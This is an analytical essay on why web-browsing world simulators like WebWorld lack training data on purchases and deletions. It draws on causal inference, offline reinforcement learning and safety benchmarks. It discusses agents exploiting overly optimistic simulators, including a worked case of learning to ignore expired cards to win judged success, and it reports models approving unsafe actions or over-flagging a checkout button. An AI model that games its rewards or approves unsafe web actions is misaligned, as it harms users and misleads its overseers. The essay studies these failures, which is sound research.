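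Of the task-driven sessions, Xiao and colleagues kept only those that succeeded. This probably removed many of the sessions in which "Place order" led to a problem such as a declined card, a sold-out item or an expired login, because a session that ends that way has usually failed. Sessions in which the agent corrected an error and then succeeded would remain, so the refusals left in the data are likely to be ones an agent could fix, such as a missing postcode. If the team accepted a checkout page as success, as Explorer's checker did, the remaining sessions may also lack order confirmations.

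Limits on length also remove records. Xiao and colleagues discarded sessions with more than 30 turns or 30,000 tokens. At the average page length in Chae and colleagues' data, 30,000 tokens would hold only seven pages. WebWorld's pages must often be shorter, because some of its sessions run to 30 turns. Even so, a length limit is more likely to remove purchases than menu clicks, because purchases come at the end of long sessions.

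More data may have been lost during training, where the maximum length was 20,000 tokens. If the training software cut off the excess, sessions of 20,000 to 30,000 tokens lost their final pages, where a confirmation would appear.

Other projects remove surprising results on purpose. To teach models what the controls on a page are for, Li and colleagues had a language model score each recorded interaction by how clearly the change on the page revealed the control's function, then discarded the lowest-scoring 30%. Their example of a bad record is a "view more" button that unexpectedly leads to a login page. That record is misleading about the purpose of "view more", but it would be valuable for a simulator because it shows what can happen when a visitor isn't logged in. An expired session can interrupt a checkout in the same way.

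Wang and colleagues repair failed sessions instead of throwing them away. A stronger model can delete redundant steps and rewrite the task to fit what the site allows. In one case, an agent was looking for a review that didn't exist, and the model revised both the task and the record so that the agent could succeed. The repaired session is a better demonstration for an agent to imitate but worse evidence about the website, because the steps that showed the failure may be gone.

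Each of these filters suits its original purpose, but it causes problems when someone reuses data cleaned for agents to train a simulator, which needs failures as much as successes. Reused agent sessions make up a small part of WebWorld's training set.

### Reasons for caution

The teams had good reasons to avoid destructive actions, the strongest being harm to other people. A false order wastes a shop's time and perhaps postage, a false booking can keep a real guest out of a hotel, and a deleted post may have been part of a conversation. The harm grows with the number of sessions. If one in a thousand of WebWorld's 293,511 random sessions had placed an order, shops would have received nearly 300 unwanted orders.

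The point where harm begins is less obvious. WebWorld's prompts include "add to cart" as a model action, while de Valois-Franklin and colleagues warn that apparently harmless steps can reserve scarce stock, create customer records or trigger messages. Their declared programs recorded the addresses of carts, checkouts, booking pages and login pages but never opened them. Both positions are defensible, because adding an item to a cart may hold nothing back from other customers at a large clothes shop but may lock a seat for several minutes on a ticket site. A crawler that visits hundreds of thousands of unfamiliar sites can't easily detect which kind of cart each one uses.

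Real purchases would make data collection much more expensive. A successful Explorer session cost about $0.28, and a Fara-7B session about $1. If each session also bought a $20 item, 10,000 sessions would cost an extra $200,000. Refunds would recover some of the money, but somebody would have to request them, and the shops would have to process orders that were never genuine.

Purchases also require personal information. Xiao and colleagues did not use invented identities when filling in forms or run an automated process to remove personal details from their data, so they warn that WebWorld's training text may contain some. Records of completed checkouts would add names, addresses and perhaps parts of card numbers, and a model can sometimes reproduce text it was trained on. Pahuja and colleagues avoided this problem by using no personal information, and prompted their agents to stop before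 payment so that no transactions or bookings took place.

The law is unsettled. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues report that in August 2026 a US federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent. The agent worked inside its users' own accounts, and the dispute centred on its developer's decision not to identify it to the retailer's site as an AI agent. Customers wanted the purchases in that case, so a research team that placed orders only to see what happened would probably have a harder time defending itself.

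Following robots.txt doesn't settle whether collection is permitted either. Li and colleagues call their collection legally safe because it follows the file, but de Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that robots.txt guides crawlers and doesn't authorize access. A site's terms may forbid automated orders even if its robots.txt doesn't block crawlers from the checkout. Wang and colleagues avoided the issue by working only in environments where they had permission.

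These reasons justify keeping crawlers away from strangers' checkouts, but they are much weaker for a shop the researchers run or an account they own and are willing to lose.

### What probably gets through

Neither WebWorld's nor Explorer's published statistics count destructive transitions, so Explorer's 415,000 clicks may include a few on "Send" or "Delete". Awadallah and colleagues come closest to giving a figure when they state that they have no data beyond critical points, but their statement describes a rule they enforced rather than a search of the finished dataset. The rule also relied on a language model's reading of screenshots, which could be wrong. Xiao and colleagues list WebWorld's data as open, so others could at least search it for clicks on labels like "Send" or "Delete" and examine the pages that follow.

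WebWorld's training data probably contains some purchases, deletions or similar actions. The paper shows no ban on them for some of the exploring agents, the random crawler could submit contact forms, and the task-driven sessions may have included bookings on test sites. One of the reused datasets also appears to be OS-Genesis, whose web sessions come from WebArena, where agents can post and delete freely.

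The destructive transitions in the data are probably unrepresentative. Sending a message through a public form takes only a few steps and requires no account or payment, so such messages may make up most of the destructive transitions from live sites. Paid orders and account deletions require nearly everything the crawlers lacked, so any examples are more likely to come from a few sandbox sites.

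## What training does where examples are missing

A model could learn something from a thousand purchases among three million transitions, but a training set with none gives it no direct information about what follows a click on "Place order". Collecting more data under the same rules doesn't change that.

To see why, sort the transitions by kind of action, such as clicks on "Next page", completed search boxes, placed orders and deleted accounts. Let $f_k$ be the share of all transitions that belong to kind $k$. Let $\ell_k(\theta)$ be the average log-probability penalty on that kind. With $K$ kinds of action, WebWorld's training loss becomes

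$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \bar{T}\,\Big[f_1\,\ell_1(\theta) + f_2\,\ell_2(\theta) + \dots + f_K\,\ell_K(\theta)\Big]$$

Here $\bar{T}$ is the average number of transitions in a trajectory, a constant that doesn't affect which weights are best.

If nobody recorded an order, the share of orders in the data is zero and their term drops out of the training loss. Two models that differ only in what they predict after "Place order" then have the same loss, even if one predicts a sensible confirmation page and the other an unrelated page, so training does not favor the first model.

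Unlike actions missing from the data, orders that make up only one transition in a million still affect training, because predicting them badly raises the loss slightly. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when the probabilities for orders are right too. Real training is more limited. WebWorld's main training stage, for example, goes through the data only once, so each recorded order influences only one weight update.

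A simulator trained without any recorded orders will still predict a page after a click on "Place order". Part of that prediction comes from the base model, the general language model the simulator was built from. The rest comes from training on other actions, because the same weights produce every prediction. A model trained on many clicks on "Submit" and "Add to cart" may learn that the site's menu stays in place and that an empty field leads to an error message. Both are also true of many checkouts. But it may also learn that clicks are harmless and that going back restores everything, which is not true of placing an order.

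*Active and Passive Causal Inference Learning* (2023) distinguishes filling a gap between known cases, which may work, from predicting beyond them, which is much harder. It isn't obvious which of these a model does when it predicts the result of deleting an account. Removing an item from a cart and logging out may be similar enough to deletion for the model to predict the next page, but neither action permanently erases data.

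### Positivity: treatments that nobody received

Statisticians met this problem in medicine long before anyone built a web simulator. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, describe the study of treatment effects as a missing-data problem. Each patient either receives a treatment or doesn't, so one of the two possible outcomes is always missing. Researchers can fill it in by comparing similar patients, but only if patients of every type have some chance of being in either group:

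$$0 < \Pr(z = 1 \mid v) < 1$$

Here $z = 1$ means that the patient received the treatment, and $v$ is the patient's recorded characteristics. Statisticians call this condition positivity, or overlap. For a simulator, the page corresponds to the patient, the click to the treatment and the next page to the outcome. If agents will later take an action on a page, that action must have some chance of occurring on that page in the data. A checkout page fails this condition if crawlers are not allowed to click "Place order".

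*Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) distinguishes two ways the positivity assumption can fail. A violation is deterministic if some people could not have received the treatment, and stochastic if they could have but nobody in the sample did. A larger sample can fix only the stochastic violation. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives a deterministic example from stroke care, where guidelines rule out clot-dissolving drugs for patients who arrive more than 24 hours after the stroke. A prompt that prohibits payments creates much the same kind of violation.

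The two violations can look identical in the data. Zivich and colleagues give a table in which all 15 people of one type received the treatment. Such people may always receive it. But if each had a 1% chance of not receiving it, a sample of 15 would still contain no untreated person about 86% of the time, since $0.99^{15} \approx 0.86$. Telling the two violations apart requires knowing how the data arose.

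For web data, some of the reasons examples are missing are public. Where WebWorld's prompts prohibited deletions, more sessions would add only accidental ones. No ban on purchases was published for the random crawler, so they count as rare rather than prohibited, but the crawler was so unlikely to complete a checkout that more crawling would hardly help.

Even when the training data contains some examples, there can be too few to learn from. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance on well-being are selective* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate what would happen if everyone in New Zealand who didn't attend religious services began to do so. Only about 2–3% of non-attenders start attending monthly in a given year. Six rounds of data, 62 background variables and machine learning were not enough to answer the question. A simulator trained on a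 handful of purchases scattered over thousands of differently built shops would have a similar problem.

*A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* gives an example of a model that fits its data perfectly but fails where examples are missing. Each person starts with a value of 0 or 1, and treatment adds 1 to it, but nobody in the data is treated. A rule that predicts no change for untreated people and a final value of 0 for all treated people fits every record. It is wrong for every treated person, because their true value is 1 or 2.

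### Deficient support: the blind spots in a log

Companies with recommendation systems face a related problem. They have logs of what they recommended and how customers responded, and they want to know how a different policy (a rule for choosing actions) would have done. A standard method multiplies each logged reward by the weight

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy that produced the log and $\pi$ is the new one. If the new policy chooses an action three times as often as the old one did, each record of that action counts three times.

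The method works only if the old policy sometimes chose each action that the new policy might choose. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) covers cases where it did not. In those cases, the method in effect assigns a reward of zero to actions with no logged examples.

In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards run from −1 to 0, so zero is the best possible result. A good policy earns −0.1 on average and a bad one earns −0.7. If the bad policy chooses unlogged actions 60% of the time, and each would earn −1, those actions account for −0.6 of its true score. The log contains none of them, so the bad policy's estimated score is −0.1, the same as the good policy's. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that this kind of mistake can persist even with infinite data.

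A simulator generates a page for any action, including those missing from its training data. This resembles extrapolating rewards to unlogged actions, one of the remedies that Sachdeva and colleagues test, and its accuracy depends on the extrapolation. They found it particularly effective to restrict the choice to policies that rarely take unlogged actions. A web agent restricted this way would learn to avoid the "Place order" button, so it wouldn't help a user who wants it to buy something.

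### Coverage: when practice in a learned model carries over

Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records without further contact with the real environment, is closer to the situation of a web simulator. Its theory measures coverage with a ratio:

$$c^{\pi} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}$$

The numerator is how often an agent following policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ on page $s$, and the denominator is how often the data contain that pair. In a made-up example, an agent clicks "Place order" on a certain page in 5% of its steps, but this click makes up only one in 100,000 recorded transitions. The ratio is then at least 5,000, and it would be infinite if the data contained no such click.

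*Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) traces the idea to a 2003 paper by Rémi Munos. In its own results, the number of examples needed for a good policy grows in proportion to an upper limit on this ratio. The related term "concentrability" appears in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008). That paper assumes that the learner can sample any action from any state, which isn't possible in a live shop.

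Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound that applies to models trained by maximum likelihood, as WebWorld is. Let $\hat{\pi}$ be the policy that an agent learns inside the simulator and $\pi'$ any other policy. Then

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi') + \epsilon_{\text{plan}} + \frac{c^{\hat{\pi}} + c^{\pi'}}{2}\, H\, \epsilon_{\text{model}}$$

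$J$ is a policy's expected total cost in the real environment. The term $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is how far the learned policy falls short of $\pi'$ inside the simulator, $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the simulator's average error on the kinds of transition it was trained on, and $H$ depends on the range of costs and how far ahead they count. If either policy takes an action that the data lack, its ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, however small the average error is.

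Ross and Bagnell also point out that training can make the problem worse, because a model may badly underestimate the penalty for actions with few records, and an agent trained to minimize penalties will then seek out those actions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, likewise warn that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. If every simulated order succeeds immediately, an agent may learn to click "Place order" without checking the total. Ross and Bagnell propose running the learned policy in the real system, adding the results to the data and retraining. On live shops, this would mean placing real orders.

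Some agents don't need training data that cover every action. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) describes a method that uses pessimistic estimates where the data leave outcomes uncertain. The learned policy is about as good as any policy the data cover, provided that the true model is among the candidate models. An agent that only compares camera prices could therefore do well even if the data contain no purchases. If the recordings stop before the purchase, an agent meant to complete purchases is guaranteed only to do about as well as policies that also stop there.

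*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarizes a stricter result. If the best policy's ratio is infinite, no method can guarantee an improvement over the policy that collected the data. Practice sessions generated by the simulator don't remove this limit, because they draw on the same records. In offline learning, coverage comes from the data, and the learner can't add to it (*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

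These theorems are about guarantees, though. An infinite ratio means the data alone can't ensure a good prediction, but the prediction may still be good.

### Reweighting and duplication

Two simple remedies, giving destructive transitions more weight in training and copying them, have no effect when the data contain none. If $w_k$ is the extra weight for kind $k$, its term in the loss becomes $w_k f_k \ell_k(\theta)$, which is zero for any weight when $f_k = 0$. Copying examples has the same effect as weighting them, and it requires at least one example to copy.

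*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) states more generally that reweighting suits problems where the training data include every kind of case that occurs in use, even if the proportions differ. The paper extends the method to cases outside the training data, but this requires a validation set that includes some of them. For a simulator, somebody would still have to record a few real purchases.

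Reweighting can help with actions that are rare but present in the data, for example by keeping millions of menu clicks from swamping a few hundred orders. But it may work less well than the formula suggests. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tried importance weights of up to 256 to 1 on standard neural networks. The weighting had a significant effect early in training, but for most ratios the effect had vanished by the end. Penalizing large network weights restored some of it.

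WebWorld's single pass through its data might be short enough for the effect to last, but this is a guess, since Byrd and Lipton studied classification rather than the generation of whole pages. Heavy duplication is also risky because a model that sees the same 30 confirmation pages a thousand times may memorize those shops instead of learning how shops work.

### Missing because of the consequences

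Teams collecting web data leave out actions because of what those actions do. The more an action costs and the harder it is to undo, the more likely a team is to prohibit it. Unlike random data loss, this makes the remaining transitions a biased sample. The simulator therefore has the fewest examples of the actions for which a wrong prediction could matter most.

Zivich and colleagues mention a medical parallel. Hospitals normally don't give penicillin to patients with a known allergy, so their records contain little about how such patients respond. A few cases exist because of medical mistakes, but they may not be typical, since a mistake is perhaps more likely when the allergy is mild or poorly documented. Similarly, a destructive click made despite a ban probably happened on a page with little warning. A simulator trained on such clicks could learn that deletions usually happen without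 a confirmation dialog.

Cleaning can add a second distortion by removing failures. Suppose a training set has 3 million transitions, of which 30, or one in 100,000, are destructive, and all 30 are orders. Before cleaning there were 40 orders, but shops refused 10 because of declined cards or sold-out items, and the team kept only the successful ones.

Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to success after "Place order". For simplicity, ignore the details of the pages and treat all the checkouts as alike. The orders then contribute the following penalties:

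$$\text{before cleaning: } -30 \log q - 10 \log (1-q) \qquad\qquad \text{after cleaning: } -30 \log q$$

The first expression is smallest at $q = 0.75$, the true success rate. The second is smallest at $q = 1$, where the model predicts that no order ever fails. The cleaned training data contain few successful orders and no refused ones. They would be the same if the shops had refused 300 orders instead of 10, so they contain no information about the refusal rate.

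Reweighting makes this worse. If the team counts each of the 30 orders a thousand times, orders make up about 1% of the training weight instead of 0.001%, and training pushes the model harder towards wrongly predicting that orders always succeed.

The example is harsher than WebWorld's actual cleaning, since Xiao and colleagues selected only the task-driven sessions for success.

An average test score would probably not reveal the problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a test has 10,000 transitions, of which 10, or 0.1%, are destructive. If $A$ is the average score on the ordinary cases and $D$ the average on the destructive ones, both out of 100, the overall score is

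$$0.999\,A + 0.001\,D$$

A model that fails every destructive case scores only 0.1 points lower than one that gets them all right, if they do equally well on everything else.

Published scores are far too imprecise to show a difference of 0.1 points. Xiao and colleagues built a test called WebWorld-Bench, in which a language model judges whether a predicted page correctly reflects the effect of an action. They describe WebWorld's largest version as matching Claude Opus 4.1, although the two scored 71.0 and 71.3. Changing the judge from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.1 lowered the smallest version's score from 70.1 to 67.6. The team also collected the test cases the same way as the training data, so purchases and deletions are probably about as rare in the test as in training.

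### What the base model may already know

The strongest reason to doubt that the gap matters is that a simulator can also learn about purchases and deletions from ordinary text. WebWorld was built from Qwen3, a family of language models trained on very large amounts of text. That text probably includes help pages about closing an account, posted order confirmations, forum questions about declined cards, and the source code of shop software. GitHub's instructions for deleting a repository are public, and a model trained on them could predict the warning dialog and the second "Delete this repository" button without a recorded click on either. Nobody has shown how much of this material was in the training data of WebWorld's base model, so this is an inference from how developers train language models.

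Xiao and colleagues rely on this background knowledge. They took most of their web addresses from collections used to train language models, so that the crawled pages would resemble what the base model had already learned.

Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that a model's existing knowledge helps a great deal. Claude Opus 4.1 scored as well as WebWorld without any training on WebWorld's transitions. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 26.9 untrained and 50.2 after training on 500 transitions with written reasoning. A model can hardly learn how websites work from so few examples. More likely, it learned the expected output format and became able to use knowledge it already had. Xiao and colleagues likewise attribute the low scores of untrained open models to a format mismatch.

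Training on recorded browsing still helped. The same base model scored 62.5 after training on 10,000 reasoning examples, while the version first trained on the full WebWorld data scored 70.1 with only 1,000. These scores come mostly from ordinary pages, so they only indirectly support the argument about deletions and purchases.

Zivich and colleagues explain that a statistical model can estimate results for combinations that never occur in a sample, because its built-in assumptions act as outside information. Those assumptions must be correct, even when the model uses flexible machine learning. When Zivich and colleagues applied one such method to their table, it gave a usable estimate if each group it formed had to contain at least ten people, but could fail if the minimum was five. Their data had no untreated people of the missing type in either case, so the difference came from the minimum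 group size. In a language model, the corresponding assumptions are spread over billions of weights and can't easily be inspected.

Uehara and Sun also show that if an environment consists of separate parts that change independently enough, the data need to cover what happens to each part, not every combination of parts. A simulator might therefore combine a confirmation dialog learned from one site with an account page learned from another. This works less well for parts that no record includes, such as a shop's stock count or the balance on a customer's card.

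General text can probably supply the typical wording of a page and the usual steps. A model trained on it is likely to have learned that sites often ask for a password before they delete an account, that a declined card leads back to the payment form, and that an order confirmation has an order number. It may also have learned about effects that web recordings rarely capture, such as refunds that fail days later. This could be enough for an agent that needs to recognize a final warning before a deletion.

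Pretraining can't supply the rules of a site that nobody has written about. A small shop may empty a guest's cart after twenty minutes or refuse to deliver to a post office box, and these rules might not appear anywhere public. Rules also change after pretraining ends.

The frequency of each outcome is even harder to learn from text. People ask for help when a payment fails but rarely write about one that succeeds, and most real confirmation pages are private. Text may therefore make failures look too common, while session data filtered to keep successful sessions make them look too rare. These errors can't be expected to cancel out. An agent has good reason to learn to check the order history after every purchase if one payment in three fails in the simulator, but no reason to if payments there never fail.

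Simulator training could also weaken what the base model knew. In the invented example, the 30 orders might barely change its expectations about declined cards. The tens of thousands of successful sessions in the same data could change them more, by teaching the model that whatever an agent attempts on a website tends to work.

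## What simulators predict for actions they have hardly seen

Xiao and colleagues, who built WebWorld, write in their paper's limitations section that it generates "overly optimistic outcomes that cater to the agent's action". They call this sycophancy, a word usually used for chatbots that agree too readily with their users. In a simulator, it means that an agent that clicks "Place order" tends to get its order, even where a real shop would have refused it.

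The paper's impact statement repeats the warning and adds that the bias may make it harder to train robust agents. Neither passage gives an example or a number, so it's unclear how often WebWorld wrongly predicts success for refused actions, or whether the bias affects payments more than search filters. Xiao and colleagues don't explain what causes the bias or connect it to the purchases and deletions missing from the training data.

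Other causes are possible. The team filtered out failed task sessions and unchanged pages, which would make actions look more reliable than they are. The base model may also have had this tendency before it was trained on any recorded browsing.

Predicting that an action will succeed is often correct, since most buttons on most websites work as labelled. A simulator is too optimistic only if it predicts success more often than actions succeed on real sites. Measuring this requires a set of actions that real sites refused, along with the pages that followed. No published test appears to do this for purchases, deletions or other destructive actions on websites, so the available evidence comes from related problems.

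### What WebWorld-Bench rewards

WebWorld-32B, the largest version of WebWorld, nearly tied with Claude Opus 4.1 on WebWorld-Bench, but it could still have a strong bias towards predicting that actions succeed, because none of the benchmark's nine parts focuses on refused actions, purchases or deletions. Two parts cover large and small changes to a page, one covers sessions of more than ten steps, one covers multiple tabs, four use other page formats, and one requires a description in words.

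Xiao and colleagues collected the test cases the same way as the training data, so the test cases probably have the same gap. If they filtered out unchanged pages there too, a simulator could never lose points for predicting that clicking a dead button changes the page.

GPT-4o assigns the main score, called factuality. It receives the session so far, the action, the predicted page and the actual next page, and checks the prediction for the action's "main and most direct expected effect". A prediction scores 1.0 if it clearly shows this effect, 0.7 if it mostly shows it, 0.4 if it changes the right kind of element in largely the wrong way, and 0 if the effect is missing. GPT-4o ignores small differences in content and formatting.

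Access to the true page should let the judge catch false successes. But the instructions define the effect by what the action was meant to do, and the true page serves only as a reference. That leaves it unclear how to score a refusal. Suppose an agent clicked "Place order" and the shop declined the card:

| Predicted page | Score if the judge looks for the intended effect | Score if the judge follows the true page |
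|---|---|---|
| Order confirmation | 1.0 | 0 |
| Message about a declined card | 0 | 1.0 |

The team surely intended the second reading, and a capable judge would probably adopt it. But Xiao and colleagues don't report how GPT-4o treated refused actions, so any that did reach the test may have earned points for models that predicted success.

The benchmark's other score measures realism. The judge compares the predicted page with the true one, both unlabeled, and picks the more believable. On average, it picked WebWorld-8B's page 42.2% of the time. The judge's instructions describe a believable page as a "logical and complete consequence of the action", a description that fits an order confirmation better than an error message.

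### Recognizing risk without predicting the page

An agent may not need the exact next page if it can at least tell that a click is risky. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, tested this ability with actions from 193 real websites. Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each site looking for actions that change something, and labelled them by risk:

- safe, for trivial effects, such as typing a review without submitting it
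- low, for minor and reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a cart
- high, for effects that are significant, irreversible or felt by others, such as deleting an account or posting a review.

The annotators first completed any steps an action required, such as filling in a form before recording the click that submits it. They carried out an action only if they couldn't otherwise tell how risky it was, and could then revise the label. Three reviewers checked the results. The dataset has 4,939 actions by the paper's main count, but the totals for the three labels add up to 4,956.

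Because of this restraint, probably nobody saw the pages that many of the high-risk actions would have led to. WebGuard can therefore test risk labels but not predicted pages. The paper mentions predicting outcomes, but its scores cover only the labels.

The general models of 2025 did poorly. GPT-4o had the best average accuracy, 57.5%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 recognized 26% to 51% of the high-risk actions, depending on the set of test sites and whether it was given text or screenshots. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, on WebGuard's labels raised its accuracy from 37% to 80% and the share of high-risk actions it recognized from 20% to 76%. These models are all old now, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

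Models also sometimes overestimate risk. In one example, a model labelled a "Checkout" button as high-risk, although clicking it need not submit an order. The model seems to have judged the button by its wording rather than by how such sites work. Zheng and colleagues suggest that better world models of websites could help, but these will be harder to build if the training data seldom shows what follows the final click.

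More recent tests use different data, so their scores aren't comparable with WebGuard's. *OSGuard* (2026) covers agents that operate a whole computer. In its test of single actions, an existing guardrail called DeAction caught only 21% of the unsafe actions, although 82% of the actions it flagged were unsafe.

*Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing web simulators themselves. It gives each model a user's goal, a security policy, the state of a web page and a proposed action. The model must describe what would happen, identify the evidence that matters for safety, and then decide whether to carry out the action, ask the user or block it. The 3,000 test cases include unauthorized payments, subscriptions and changes to records, as well as phishing and other attacks.

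Human evaluators rated 86.1% of ten models' predictions on 300 of these cases as plausible. Calculated from the published shares, the rate was about 86.5% for unsafe actions and about 84.5% for safe ones. Models therefore seem able to write believable predictions even when an action is risky, which is consistent with the idea that they learned the usual wording from general text.

However, Hu and colleagues didn't carry out any of the actions on live sites, so nobody compared the predictions with real outcomes. A plausible prediction can also leave out the most important fact. In one of their examples, a model predicts that a software update will install successfully but omits that the update comes from an unverified source.

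Hu and colleagues also tested general models from Qwen3, the family on which Xiao's team based WebWorld:

| Model | Unsafe actions approved | Cases needing a question recognized | Prohibited actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.8% | 0.2% | 99.0% |
| WebWorld-8B | 7.0% | 0.5% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0% | 78.2% | 58.5% |
| WebWorld-14B | 3.3% | 12.7% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.2% | 33.0% | 89.9% |
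| WebWorld-32B | 5.2% | 40.6% | 82.5% |

At every size, WebWorld approved more unsafe actions than the general model did. The smallest WebWorld model approved them in about 168 of 2,400 cases, compared with about 20 for the general model of the same size. Training on recorded browsing may have made the WebWorld models more likely to approve them. But each model ran only once, the wording of the prompts could differ between models, and Xiao's team trained WebWorld to write pages, not to make security decisions.

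General models can also do worse than WebWorld. On the 300-case subset, GPT-5.6 approved 11.3% of the unsafe actions and Claude Opus 4.8 approved 12.9%, compared with 6.3% for WebWorld-8B.

### False successes in games and software tools

False successes are easier to count in a text game, because the game's program decides whether an action works. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) studied three open models in ALFWorld, a game about household chores. At each of 1,590 decision points, the model had to predict the game's reply to each of four actions, one of which could not work, such as taking an object from a place the agent had already left. The prompt listed "Nothing happens." among the example replies, so the model had been told what a failure looks like.

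Llama-3.1-8B predicted that 86% of the impossible actions would succeed, compared with 25% for Qwen3.8-27B and 27% for Gemma-4-31B, which are larger models. When the models first had to output whether an action's preconditions held, the rates fell to 32% for Llama, 11% for Qwen and 3% for Gemma. However, Llama then also rejected a quarter of the actions that would have worked.

None of these models had gone through WebWorld's training, so a simulator can be too optimistic for reasons other than missing web transitions. The larger models had lower rates, which suggests that part of the problem may shrink as models improve. However, a checkout is much more complicated than this game and can reject an order in many ways.

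Examples of similar actions that worked can mislead a simulator. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) describes a simulator that looks up past transitions before making a prediction. When an agent tried to take a soap bottle from a bin, the simulator retrieved a case in which an agent had taken a different bottle from a shelf. It predicted success, but the environment returned "Nothing happens." This example was chosen to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. A web simulator might similarly predict that an order will succeed at one shop because similar orders succeeded at another.

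*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports a related bias in Diplomacy, a board game in which all players' moves take effect together. When a language model simulated the game without knowing the other players' moves, an agent's plans looked more successful than they were in the real game. The same problem arises in an online shop when another customer buys the last lamp before the agent does.

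*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) removed most of this uncertainty by giving seven recent models a software tool's complete stored data and the code behind each action. In contrast to the earlier results, all seven correctly left the data unchanged after every failed action, although the test included only 20 of these. Models may therefore predict false successes mainly when they can't see the rules or stored data that would make an action fail.

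The models had much more trouble with actions that worked. They updated all the stored data correctly in only 10% to 23% of the cases where something had to change. When an action made five changes, no model got more than 4% of the cases right.

The message about the action was often correct even when the data were wrong. For four of the models, this happened in 50% to 64% of the failed updates that involved at least three changes. The scores somewhat understate the models' accuracy, because some fields held clock times that no model could have predicted. Still, an order changes several stored records at once, so a simulator could write a correct confirmation page and then keep an incorrect record of the shop's data.

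Several simulators built to train agents don't seem to have comparable figures. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) introduces Simia, in which a model invents realistic replies from software tools it can't access, using their specifications and a reference session as guides. UI-Simulator also prompts an existing model instead of training a new one. Word2World, a trained simulator, scored only 7.0% for factuality on WebWorld-Bench, but Xiao and colleagues attribute this to its different page format, so the score doesn't measure optimism.

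### Placing an order with an expired card

Suppose a customer's saved card expired last month, and an agent practising in a simulator clicks "Place order". A real shop would normally show the payment form again and ask for another card. The table lists several ways a simulator could get this wrong. These are hypotheses, because nobody appears to have published a test of this case.

| Possible error | What the simulator shows | What the agent could learn |
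|---|---|---|
| False success | A confirmation with an order number | Expiry dates don't matter |
| No change | The same checkout page, without a message | Click "Place order" again |
| Vague confirmation | "Thank you, we have received your request" | Any thank-you page completes a purchase |
| Later contradiction | A message about the declined card, but a new order in the order history | Error messages can be ignored |

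The false success has the most support, from Xiao and colleagues' warning and from the text games. Even a good simulator can make this error. If the checkout page shows only the last four digits of the card, no model could infer that the card has expired. Even if the page includes the expiry date, the simulator also needs today's date, which many pages don't display.

A model that has learned that most of a page stays the same after a click might naturally predict that an action it has hardly seen leaves the page unchanged. WebWorld may be less prone to this error because its team removed transitions with no page change from the data. Liu and colleagues saw a similar error with their software tools, where many models predicted no changes for actions that made five or more. An agent trained on such predictions could learn to click again, which could place a duplicate order on a real shop.

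The vague confirmation could come from contact forms, which crawlers can submit much more easily than orders. A simulator trained on many pages that thank visitors for their message might produce a similar page after an order, without an order number or a total. If the order should have succeeded, that page might still get full marks on WebWorld-Bench, because the judge ignores small differences.

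Contradictions appear only later in a session. An agent might delete a saved address, see a page without it, and find it back in the list a few clicks later. According to Xiao and colleagues, the simulators built by Chae's and Gao's teams take only the latest page as input. They can hardly avoid such contradictions, because once the agent has moved on, that page may no longer show that the address is gone.

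WebWorld also takes the earlier pages as input, so its later predictions could reflect the deletion. WebWorld-32B scored 77.0% for factuality on sessions of more than ten steps, but the judge assessed one predicted page at a time and did not check whether the whole session was consistent.

### Effects on agents that practise in a simulator

The model that judges DynaWeb's practice sessions cannot check a real shop, so it may well count a convincing false confirmation as a completed purchase. Training would then reinforce the choices that led to that confirmation.

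To see when this favours carelessness, compare an agent that ignores expiry dates with one that replaces an expired card before ordering. Let $e$ be the share of practice checkouts with an expired card, $q$ the probability that the simulator confirms an order despite the expired card, and $r$ the probability that the careful agent replaces the card and completes the order. If orders with valid cards always succeed and the judge accepts every confirmation, the agents' success rates in practice are:

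$$\text{ignores the date: } (1-e) + e\,q \qquad\qquad \text{replaces the card: } (1-e) + e\,r$$

The careless agent does better whenever $q$ is greater than $r$. In a real shop, $q$ would be close to zero. Replacing a card takes several steps, each of which can go wrong, and DynaWeb's practice sessions end after five steps, so $r$ might be 0.8. If $q$ is 0.95 in the simulator, an agent does better there by ignoring the date.

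The advantage of ignoring expiry dates is small if expired cards are rare. With 2% of cards expired, it is $0.02 \times (0.95 - 0.8) = 0.003$, or three sessions in a thousand. The agent might therefore never learn to check expiry dates, rather than learn to ignore them. In a simulator that always refused expired cards, checking would raise the success rate by 0.016, about five times as much. The agent could learn to check from the real recordings that make up half of DynaWeb's training sessions only if some of them included a declined card.

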